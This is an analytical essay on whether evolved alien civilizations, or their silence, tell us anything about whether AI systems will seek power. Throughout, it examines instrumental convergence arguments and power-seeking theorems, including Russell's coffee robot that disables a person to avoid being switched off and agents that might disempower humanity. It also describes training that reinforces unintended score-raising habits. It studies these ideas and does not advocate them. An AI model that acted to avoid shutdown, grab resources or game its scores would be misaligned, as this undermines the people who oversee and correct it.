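# Can evolved alien civilizations test claims about what artificial agents will want?

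## Why aliens are used as evidence about artificial agents

Arguments from alien civilizations are a small but recurring part of the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would try to gather power and resources. They raise the question of whether facts about evolved aliens are evidence about AI systems that engineers train. The relevant fact might be that such aliens would spread from star to star once they had the technology, or that many have had the chance and evidently have not taken it.

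People who use aliens as evidence about artificial agents usually make one of two inferences. The inference from silence is that we see no civilization that has spread to other star systems and used their matter and energy, so powerful agents must not generally expand in this way, and future AI systems probably will not either. The inference from origin is that aliens would be ambitious because they evolved, but AI systems did not evolve and so need not be ambitious. Both inferences tend to reassure, but they are hard to combine. If evolution reliably produces ambitious creatures, we ought to see signs of their expansion, so accepting the inference from origin makes the silence harder to explain.

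No one has observed an alien civilization. In June, Mogensen (2026) described in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* a search that found no artificial signals from a comet that came from another star system. In late September, Starr (2026) reported in *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention* that there was still no concrete sign of life beyond Earth, let alone of technology. The absence of aliens is the only observation available, so any claim about their motives is a deduction from theory, chiefly evolutionary biology.

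### Fermi's question

The puzzle about that absence goes back to a lunch in 1950, which the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio describe in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*. The physicist Enrico Fermi was visiting the Los Alamos laboratory and walking to lunch with three colleagues when one of them mentioned a New Yorker cartoon of aliens stealing New York City's trash cans. During the meal Fermi suddenly asked, "Where is everybody?" People still disagree about exactly what he meant, but most have taken him to be surprised that we see no sign of anyone else in the galaxy.

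The surprise comes from comparing the time a civilization would need to colonize the Milky Way with the time it could have had. *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009) reports estimates of one million to a hundred million years for colonization. The low figures assume probes that build copies of themselves from local material at each stop, so that their number grows exponentially. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the median Earth-like planet in the galaxy is roughly 1.9 billion years older. A civilization that arose on such a planet at our own pace would therefore have had about nineteen times as long as the slowest estimate requires.

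Ćirković lists other assumptions the paradox needs, including Copernicanism, the idea that there is nothing special about Earth or its inhabitants. Without it most of the puzzle goes away, because an empty sky is what we should expect if technological life is rare enough. The astronomer Michael Hart turned Fermi's remark into a formal argument in 1975. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) summarizes his argument as a conditional one. The absence of aliens from Earth calls for an explanation if civilizations capable of interstellar travel are common and old, but nobody knows whether they are.

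Astronomers could notice aliens from a distance if the aliens built on a large enough scale. The standard example is a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that harvests much of a star's light. The collectors must give off the energy again as heat, so from a distance the star looks too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Collectors at about room temperature would glow most strongly at a wavelength near ten micrometers, about twenty times the wavelength at which the Sun is brightest. A civilization that did this to most of the stars in a galaxy would change how the whole galaxy looks. Ćirković notes that astronomers have found no such galaxy, though searches for single Dyson spheres have covered only a small share of the stars.

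### The inference from silence

A recent online essay, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, argues from the absence of visible alien activity to a conclusion about AI. It starts with the usual worry that AI will become smarter than people in every way, acquire its own goals and take the Earth for its own purposes. If growth continued on the same trend, the effects would be visible across interstellar distances, such as a star suddenly brightening, dimming or vanishing. By Copernicanism, whatever can happen here has probably happened in countless other places, yet astronomers see no such effects. The essay concludes that, unless humanity is unique, some limit stops the growth before it reaches that scale, and that the usual AI catastrophe is not the thing to fear.

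A civilization could use far more energy than ours and still be invisible from afar. By the essay's rough estimate, humanity's energy use has risen by seven orders of magnitude so far and would have to rise by another three to thirteen to be visible at that distance. An AI system that seized one planet and went no further would leave the sky looking as it does now. In reply to comments, the essayist calls such a stop improbable. That may be right, but it is a judgement about what machines would do, and the absence of visible aliens was supposed to be the evidence for that judgement.

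A commenter under the essay raised a more basic objection. Astronomers see no trace of AI systems that destroyed their makers, but they also see no trace of civilizations that avoided that fate and flourished. The silence counts against both, and perhaps the simplest explanation is that nobody was there to begin with. The silence limits the product of three unknowns: how many civilizations reached the necessary technology, what share of them (or of their machines) expanded, and how likely we would be to notice. That product can be small even if any one of the three is large. If no civilization reached the technology, we cannot learn from the silence what share would have expanded.

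Writers draw very different conclusions about AI from the same sky, and those conclusions depend more on their starting assumptions about machines than on astronomical observations. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, an essay from 2012, assumes that a hostile AI would expand. It infers that hostile AI cannot be the Great Filter, the main obstacle that keeps matter from becoming lasting, spacefaring life. *The Fermi paradox implies domination* argues that AI systems come to rule their makers and restrict expansion, most likely by force. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the machines do spread, but quietly.

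### The inference from origin

The second inference does not depend on astronomy. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich present it in *The Selfish Machine?* by contrasting AI with aliens. They argue that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive and that altruism evolves only under special conditions, so intelligent aliens may well share some human vices, such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Even if the aliens we met were machines, their chain of builders would almost certainly go back to creatures that evolved. Optimists about AI reply that the analogy between aliens and AI fails here, because systems made by people have no such past.

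Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made the optimists' case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argued that intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. In animals, it arose alongside a survival instinct because both helped them reproduce. AI systems never went through that process, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Rees and Livio apply this argument to artificial agents that outlast or replace the alien civilizations that made them, and imagine these agents leading quiet, contemplative lives.

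Whether AI has escaped natural selection depends on what natural selection is. The usual definition comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who gave three conditions in 1970. Individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. For example, if one bacterium in a hundred has a molecular pump that expels an antibiotic, a weak dose of the drug might let cells with the pump leave twice as many descendants each generation as the others. If daughter cells inherit the pump, about 91 percent of the population has it after ten generations. The same arithmetic applies to a tendency to flee from danger or to fight over food. A motive of that kind, built into an agent by selection, is an inherited drive.

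The three conditions don't require DNA, or even life. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems in a competitive market already meet them. Boudry and Friederich answer that the conditions are a bare minimum, which selective breeding meets as well as natural selection in the wild does.

Even if the optimists are right that AI has no inherited drives, their conclusion does not follow. An agent can pursue something as a final goal, which it wants for its own sake, or as an instrumental subgoal, which helps it achieve a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of tax returns. Hardly anyone has a drive to fill one out, but most people do because failing to would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

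The convergence claim is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, which might include resources and survival. Its best-known statements are Bostrom's paper and Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Bostrom agrees with the optimists that an artificial mind could be far stranger than an alien. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury or its young, whereas a machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. But Bostrom thinks even that machine could have reason to send self-copying probes across the universe. If so, a machine with no evolutionary past would lack one source of ambition but could still seek to expand as a means to its final goal.

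Researchers dispute how strong that other source is. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realize that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies in the same article that intelligence does not work like that, since someone you send for coffee does not start by amassing the world's resources. Her example is a fair objection to treating such subgoals as automatic. But fetching coffee is a short task, and the person doing it cares about many other things, so the example doesn't show what an agent with a long task and few other concerns would do.

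### How engineers train an AI system

The inference from origin also depends on what AI systems went through instead of evolution. Current language models, and the agents that companies build from them, are neural networks: programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Engineers do not write these numbers by hand. They choose a measure of error, calculate for every parameter which direction of change would lower the error, and move all the parameters a small step that way. In symbols, with θ for the parameters, L for the error and η for the step size:

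θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

The term ∇L is the gradient, the list of slopes of the error with respect to each parameter. The whole procedure is called gradient-based training.

Training a language model has two main phases. In the first, the network reads an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word, so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.6 and a probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1. Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce this error, and repeating this over trillions of words produces a system that can continue almost any text plausibly. To do that well, the system has to capture a good deal about how the people who wrote the text think and what they want.

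In the second phase, reinforcement learning, the network writes whole answers or carries out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program. It has no existing text to imitate at each step. A person, another network or an automatic test scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This reinforces any habit that raises the score, including habits the engineers neither intended nor noticed.

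This seems to support Zador and LeCun, because engineers repeatedly adjust one network, and the basic procedure has no parents or offspring. But each phase of training could still lead to ambition. The first phase uses text written by evolved beings, who often write about their wish to survive and get ahead. In the second, a system may do better on a long task if it secures money, computing time or access along the way, and the scores would then favor doing so. These possibilities do not show that AI systems are ambitious, but the fact that AI did not evolve is not enough to rule it out.

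### The judgements in order

Anyone who wants to assess either inference has to make several judgements, and the later ones lean on the earlier.

1. What does the convergence claim predict? Having some reason to gather resources is a long way from crossing interstellar space, and only the second would show up in a telescope.
2. Which agents belong in the comparison? The reference class, the group of cases whose frequencies one uses to judge a new case, could be evolved civilizations, their machine successors, or anything that plans. A finding about one of these groups may not carry over to another.
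3. What would natural selection make an alien want? It might be expansion itself, or only older appetites that once served reproduction.
4. How far does gradient-based training resemble natural selection in the respects that shape motives?
5. Could AI systems come under natural selection later, for instance by copying themselves without human supervision?
6. How much should the silence change anyone's mind, when nobody knows how common civilizations are or how easily we would see their works?
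7. What do existing AI systems do when a test gives them an opening to gather resources or to avoid being switched off? Unlike aliens, they are available for experiments.

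## Stating the convergence claim so that aliens could test it

The convergence claim has weaker and stronger versions, and the same alien civilization could support one version and count against another. The weakest version is that energy, materials and staying alive are useful for almost any goal. Few people would dispute this, and we can check it without observing aliens. Alien behavior becomes relevant for stronger versions, which are about what agents actually do and how far they go in pursuing these things.

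### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's means

Omohundro (2008) used "drives" to mean tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained the idea with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it does badly by its own standard if it lets anyone switch it off. More space, time, free energy and matter would help it play, and a goal that is only about chess gives it no reason to care whom it takes them from. Omohundro said it did not matter what the goal was, or whether engineers built the system from neural networks or something else. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument while very smart people kept disputing it.

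The word "drive" is a little misleading here, since the robot has no urge to survive. Bostrom avoided the word for this reason and wrote of convergent instrumental values, which would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

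Bostrom extended the argument to interstellar expansion. Once an agent can build probes that copy themselves, it needs only one successful launch to get a large part of the reachable universe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the agent placed little value on the extra resources. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking that there really were 32, for as long as it had no better use for them.

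Bostrom also listed exceptions. An agent that can't build probes with few resources may gain too little from expansion to justify it, and one that starts late may find that others have taken everything within reach. An agent that suspects it has powerful rivals faces strategic questions that he thought nobody yet understood well. A civilization that stays home is therefore a fair test of his argument only if it could build interstellar probes with few resources and had no strong rivals.

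### Three claims in one

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that Bostrom's statement runs together two claims, and that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a third. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names them as follows:

- **Goal Realization:** certain means would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
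- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it. Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

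Watching aliens would be a poor way to test Goal Realization, which is about what would help an agent achieve its goals. A civilization spread over a thousand stars would show that expansion is possible and that somebody thought it worthwhile. A civilization that stayed home would count against Goal Realization only if it had worked out that more stars would not help it. From a distance, we could not distinguish that reason from a taboo or a lack of interest.

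Goal Pursuit is about behavior, so both kinds of civilization provide direct evidence about it. But it concerns what many agents are likely to do, so a single civilization of either kind can only make it more or less probable. A civilization that eagerly gathered resources around its own star and went no further would fit Goal Pursuit well enough. It would count only against the additional idea that the pursuit extends to other stars.

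To test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, we would need to know what happened to the artificial agents' neighbors or makers. Expansion is poor evidence for or against the claim. A civilization could settle thousands of empty systems without harming anyone, and we would learn nothing about how it treats those who stand in its way. If we looked only for expansion, we would also miss machines that wiped out their makers and never spread beyond one planet.

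### What the power-seeking theorem counts

Mathematicians can study part of this without any aliens. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, consider an idealized agent in a world with a finite number of states, such as the positions in a video game. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. An optimal policy collects as much reward over time as that world allows. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could expect to collect from then on, averaged over many possible reward functions:

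POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

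The theorem is a counting argument. Suppose an agent must end up permanently either shut down or in room A, B or C. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways. In 6 of them, shutdown gets the 4, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would choose to shut down. In the other 18, it would stay on.

Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If one option leads to a larger set of possible futures than another, and that set contains a copy of the smaller one, then under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the larger set as favor the smaller. In a toy world much like the one above, Turner and Tadepalli's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share of rearrangements that favor avoiding shutdown from a half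 to three-quarters. In a game like Pac-Man, with thousands of possible futures, the share could be far higher.

"Most" in these results means most ways of shuffling rewards among states, for an agent that already acts optimally, not most of the agents that engineers will build or that will evolve. Evolution and training both make some goals vastly more likely than others, and the proof includes neither process. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be likelier than others in practice. They also offer only as a conjecture the claim that most resembles expansion, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Aliens could not refute the theorem, but they could help test the assumption that real agents' goals are varied enough for the count to help predict their behavior.

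### Thorstad's objection and Carlsmith's reply

Thorstad thinks the count is no guide at all. He imagines someone who can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who much prefers to help. If the values placed on the two options were swapped, the person would prefer to rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most rearrangements of the person's values favor a crime, but it would not make the person more likely to commit one. People do not get their values at random, and Thorstad sees no reason to think a superintelligent machine would, if it could learn about morality and had reasonably good training data.

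He also tries to show that the same counting can give the opposite result. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favor entering it. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then engineers could remove the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland. The defenders could instead reply that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same, but then they would have to give up counting states.

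The alien counterpart of Dreamland is a civilization that withdraws into virtual worlds, where it might have endless options without leaving its planet. Bostrom considered a superintelligence that wants only enough hardware to run itself and some virtual reality. He thought it would still benefit from more resources, which it could use to run faster and for longer, make backups and build defenses. His argument depends on what resources can do, and counting states adds little to it.

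Thorstad's remaining complaint is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking control. An agent that wants to save the whales, for example, also has a reason to stay switched on. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine convergence and likewise found some tendency to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

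The best reply draws on Joe Carlsmith's long report on power-seeking AI rather than on the theorem. Carlsmith argues that companies will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, and that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. Power is useful for nearly any objective, so an agent whose objectives have gone wrong will generally have an incentive to gain and keep power. Carlsmith's argument requires only that some of these systems seek power over humans in a serious way, whereas Thorstad asks for evidence about a wide range of agents. If companies deploy many systems, it could be enough for a small share of them to seek power.

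This answers how many agents have to be dangerous, but not how badly wrong their goals have to be. Thorstad points out that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea also has the wrong goals, but nobody expects it to take over the world. The old lady example has a gap too, because it describes someone whose moral education worked, and Carlsmith doubts that we can count on that with AI. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree mostly about how well training will work, and we can't learn that from aliens who never went through training. Carlsmith's version is also almost impossible to refute with alien counterexamples, because it needs only some agents to seek power and so allows for civilizations that stay home.

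### Where convergence predicts something

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a more general proof with clearer limits. It describes each option by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent could bring about after choosing it. If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the second in every direction, as extra money or energy roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

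Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and the ranking often fails for such choices. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and two tools. The eraser removes any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The booster makes any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the eraser, which guarantees it a good result, while the booster would leave a 1 in 12 chance of disaster. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the booster, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney shows that we cannot say which tool an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals. A contented civilization that fears a few disasters and a civilization with one grand project could similarly disagree about what to do with a starship.

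Tarsney thinks convergence is most informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It is much less informative about agents in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might like, such as a quiet private life. A lone civilization with self-copying probes and an empty galaxy is in roughly the first position, so convergence should appear there if it appears anywhere. An AI system surrounded by people and other AI systems may be in the second position.

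### Inherited drives and the coffee robot

These arguments leave out the possibility that aliens would expand because they like to. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun trace the will to dominate to our history as often violent primates. They point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either. Since all of these animals are intelligent, Zador and LeCun suspect that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

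Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, replied in the online discussion that followed in 2019. He described a small decision problem in which a robot gets reward only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The optimal solution is to press the button, even though Russell gave the robot no hatred or survival instinct. He regarded the result as simple mathematics.

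Zador objected that pressing the button is optimal only because Russell set the problem up that way, and that in the real world attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun said that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that the robot would stop caring about survival once it had delivered the coffee. Both are reasonable objections to the coffee example, but neither shows that the motive needs an evolutionary origin. Russell's example shows that an instrumental subgoal can produce the same act as an inherited drive, but not how often or how strongly it will do so.

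LeCun argued that instrumental subgoals influence behavior much less than built-in objectives do, and asked how else one could explain why animals like orangutans don't try to dominate. This argument already uses an evolved creature as evidence, but the evidence is weak because an orangutan may never have worked out what domination could do for it. Bostrom expects agents to recognize instrumental reasons more reliably as they become more intelligent, so a civilization that can build starships would be a much better test than an ape.

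### Why staying home could count for more

Suppose we found an evolved civilization and knew that it could expand. If it had expanded, we could not easily tell whether it did so from an inherited drive or because it calculated that more resources would serve its goals. Only the calculation would support the convergence claim. If it had not expanded, neither the drive nor the calculation was enough to make it do so.

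Some invented numbers show how much this might matter. Suppose such a civilization has a 0.7 chance of an inherited drive strong enough to make it expand. Suppose also that instrumental reasoning, independently of that drive, has a 0.8 chance of being enough to make it expand if the convergence claim is true and a 0.1 chance if the claim is false. The chance of staying home is then 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 if the claim is true and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 if it is false, so the chance of expanding is 0.94 or 0.73.

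The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. For expansion it is 0.94/0.73, or about 1.3 to 1 in favor of convergence, which is very weak evidence. For staying home it is 0.27/0.06, or 4.5 to 1 against convergence.

Staying home counts for more than expansion because an inherited drive to expand weakens the evidence from expansion, not because the civilization ignored two reasons to go. The factor of 0.3, for the absence of a strong enough drive, appears in both figures for staying home and cancels. Staying home would therefore count against convergence by 4.5 to 1 however likely such a drive was, short of certainty. With no inherited drive at all, expansion would favor convergence by 0.8/0.1, or 8 to 1, and would be more informative than staying home.

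### What if evolution also keeps them home?

Selection might also have given aliens motives that work against expansion, such as attachment to home or impatience. Let there be some chance of a restraint that blocks expansion whatever the other motives are, and assume that this chance is the same whether or not the convergence claim is true. With the other numbers as before, the results are:

| Chance of a blocking restraint | Expansion favors convergence by | Staying home counts against it by |
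|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 10 percent | 1.3 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |

Even a 10% chance of such a restraint halves the weight of the negative case, and a 50% chance removes the asymmetry. The weight of that case therefore depends heavily on whether the restraints that evolution might plausibly produce would block expansion.

Attachment to home probably would not exempt a civilization from the convergence claim, if it only means caring about the home planet more than anywhere else. Bostrom considers an agent that cares only about one small region of space and concludes that it would still have reason to harvest the rest. It could use the material to build defenses around the region and computers to work out how best to run it. Nobody would have to leave home, because probes could do the traveling. If the convergence claim is right, such a civilization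 should still expand, and one that didn't would be evidence against the claim.

Aliens might also dislike expansion itself, thinking it wrong or disgusting to take other stars apart, whatever the benefits. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power may refuse to seek it even when power would serve its other goals. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, and the two roughly balance. We would know something about evolved aliens, but it is unclear whether that would make aversion or attraction more likely. To prevent expansion, the aversion would also have to be nearly universal, because a single dissenting group could launch a self-copying probe. So if we saw a civilization expanding, we might learn only about its most ambitious members.

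Steep discounting of the future is harder to judge. Bostrom argues that it need not stop an expansion already under way, because the cost of sending a probe millions of years from now shrinks in today's terms by the same factor as the benefit. But the benefit comes after the voyage, so it is discounted more than the cost. If a civilization discounts the future by 1 percent a year and the benefit arrives a thousand years after launch, the benefit must be more than 20,000 times the cost. At 0.01 percent a year, it need only be about 10 percent larger. Self-copying probes might meet even the higher requirement, since one launch could eventually yield millions of stars, but later stars would take longer to reach and so be discounted more. Bostrom also notes that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from developing technology at all. Very impatient civilizations might therefore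 never become able to expand, in which case they would not count as evidence for or against the convergence claim.

A species might also stay home because it is bad at working out what would serve its goals. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro said that evolution and markets remove only those irrationalities that competitors are already exploiting, whereas a self-improving machine would look for every weakness it might have. A species with no interstellar rivals is under no competitive pressure to think about the next billion years, so it might never consider whether to leave. Its staying home would then be weak evidence about what a machine that had thought the matter through would do.

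## Choosing the class of agents to compare

To argue from aliens to AI, we take a group of real or imagined agents, estimate what share of them expand, and apply that figure to an artificial agent outside the group. The figure depends heavily on which group we choose. Every such argument also has to deal with differences between the group and the artificial agent. For example, we can learn little from a species that never thought of leaving home about a machine that has. Philosophers were struggling with how to choose the group long before anyone applied the problem to AI.

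### One case, many classes

The nineteenth-century English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance*. He pointed out that every individual has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. His example was John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. We would get different estimates of Smith's chance of living to sixty-one from the records of Englishmen, of fifty-year-olds and of tuberculosis patients.

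The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works fairly well for a life insurer with records of thousands of people similar to the applicant. It fails if the insurer has figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen and for tuberculosis patients but none for people who are both, because neither group contains the other and so neither is the narrower class. The advice also helps little with AI, because the narrowest class for a future superintelligent system is that system alone, which has no record yet.

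In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the problem affects everyone, not only people who define probability as a frequency. If probability is a degree of belief, for example, we still have to decide which frequencies should guide our beliefs. Hájek suggested treating conditional probabilities as the basic ones. Smith can then have one chance of survival given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction. But a doctor still has to decide which one to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that the hard part is understanding which objective considerations ought to constrain our beliefs.

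*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. For example, a hospital that makes thousands of forecasts can compare them with what happened to patients in each overlapping group and correct its errors. Nobody can do that for alien civilizations, so the choice of class has to rest on an argument about causes.

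### Five candidate classes

Writers who compare AI with aliens usually have one of five classes in mind, though they don't always name it.

| Class | Reason to use it | Members observed so far |
|---|---|---|
| All goal-directed agents | The convergence claim is about them, and AI agents belong to the class | Animals, people, companies and AI systems, none yet able to settle another star system |
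| Evolved civilizations | They could develop the technology to expand | One, ours |
| Evolved civilizations that build AI | Their AI systems would arise in circumstances like ours | One, ours, at an early stage |
| Machine successors | They would resemble advanced AI in their abilities and needs | None |
| Neural networks trained by gradient descent | The same kind of process forms their motives | Very many, none yet able to settle another star system |

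The class of all goal-directed agents is so mixed that an average over it means very little. Insects dominate the average if we count individuals, since they outnumber everything else on the list, but if we count civilizations we have only one case. The convergence claim doesn't specify how many bees should weigh as much as one civilization, so "most agents" has no clear meaning until someone chooses the weights.

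The class of evolved civilizations looks more definite, but its only known member is humanity. When people describe what civilizations usually do, they are generalizing from human history and adjusting for what they think would differ in an alien setting. Humanity has not yet been able to settle another star system, so even the one known case doesn't show whether civilizations that can do so will.

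If we want to know what usually happens in a situation like ours, the natural class is civilizations that build AI. Narrowing the class this way brings in other causes that might matter, such as competition between the builders or their haste. But the machines would cause much of what happens, so we would need to know about machine successors too.

Machine successors probably most resemble the AI that people fear or hope for. They could copy themselves, wait out long voyages and do without food and air. But civilizations could make them in many ways, perhaps by copying their own brains or by breeding programs over many generations. A machine that began as a scan of an ambitious alien's brain might have more in common with the alien than with a language model. Some writers think most aliens we might meet would be machines, which would make this class larger but no more uniform.

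Trained neural networks are the only candidates that researchers can experiment on. They are trained the same way as the systems people worry about, but they cannot yet cross interstellar space. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from weaker systems to stronger ones, and from small temptations to enormous ones. That gap is serious too, but researchers can narrow it by testing stronger systems as they appear.

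### Comparing causes

A class is informative about a trait if the causes of that trait work the same way in the new case, and general resemblance matters much less. Birds and airplanes both stay up because air moving past a wing produces lift, and both stall if the wing tilts too steeply. Someone who had studied only birds could have warned the first aircraft designers about stalling. Many birds also migrate south in autumn, but we can't infer that airplanes will, because migration depends on hormones and the shortening days.

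Whether a civilization expands probably depends on its inherited drives, its reasoning about resources, how difficult travel is and whether anyone can stop it. Reasoning about resources should work much the same for an alien as for a machine, since a star's energy is useful to both. The same isn't true of inherited drives, because AI systems did not evolve.

We could learn from aliens what capable planners do with an empty galaxy, even if we learned nothing from them about how training shapes an AI system's motives. Neural networks would be better evidence about the effects of training. We can use both classes in one argument if we state which cause of behavior we are using each one to study.

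### When cases are interchangeable

Statisticians have a way to express the idea that cases are similar enough to learn from. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, described inference as passing from a population to a new individual. One way to justify that step is exchangeability, an idea from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Cases are exchangeable, in your judgement, if shuffling their labels would not change the probability you give to any pattern of results. For a civilization A and an AI system B, this requires among other things that

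P(A expands, B stays home) = P(A stays home, B expands)

Suppose you learn that, out of nine evolved civilizations and one AI system, exactly one stayed home. If you think the AI system is more likely than any of the civilizations to be the one that stayed, you do not regard the ten cases as exchangeable. That is a reason to hesitate before using the civilizations as a direct guide to the AI system.

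To draw conclusions about AI systems from aliens, it is often enough that the two are exchangeable once we compare like with like. Hardly anyone thinks they are exchangeable without qualification. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, explain the weaker condition for medical trials. Patients in the trial and in the wider population must have the same expected results if they get the same treatment and match on every trait that both changes the treatment's effect and differs between the two groups. Researchers must also have measured those traits. For aliens, the equivalent assumption would be that a civilization and an AI system are equally likely to expand if both have a similar drive to spread, or if both lack one.

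### The transport formula

If that assumption is right, we can correct for the fact that such drives are more common in one population than in the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a trial in Los Angeles that measured a treatment's effect in every age group. New Yorkers in the example are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. But if people of the same age respond alike in both cities, we can take the effect for each age group from Los Angeles and average these effects using the ages of New Yorkers. This is transport, and for expansion the formula is:

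P*(expand) = Σ_z P(expand | z) · P*(z)

Here z is the trait we are correcting for, in this case whether an agent has a drive to spread. P(expand | z) is the share of evolved civilizations with that value of z that expand, and P*(z) is the share of artificial agents with that value. Σ_z means we add up the results for all values of z. The asterisk marks quantities for the population we want to know about.

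Pearl and Bareinboim's version is about the effect of a treatment that experimenters assign, whereas this one uses plain frequencies among agents that already have the technology to expand. In an earlier paper, *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (2011), they showed that researchers can sometimes transport frequencies in much the same way. Researchers still need to know which causes differ between the populations, and they can't learn this from the frequencies alone.

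Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 percent of evolved civilizations inherit a drive to spread into new territory. Half of the civilizations with the drive expand, and 10 percent of the others do, so the overall share that expands is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, or 42 percent. Now suppose that only 10 percent of artificial agents have a drive that works in the same way, and that agents with and without it expand at the same rates as the corresponding civilizations. The share of agents that expands is then 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, or 14 percent, which is a third of the share for civilizations.

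This calculation assumes that the drive is the only relevant difference. If machines also need fewer resources to travel, expansion becomes more attractive both to those with the drive and to those without it. If the rates rise to 60 and 30 percent, the figure for artificial agents is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33, or 33 percent. But people might supervise AI systems so closely that few of them could launch a probe even if they wanted to. If that cut the rates to 20 and 2 percent, the figure would be about 4 percent.

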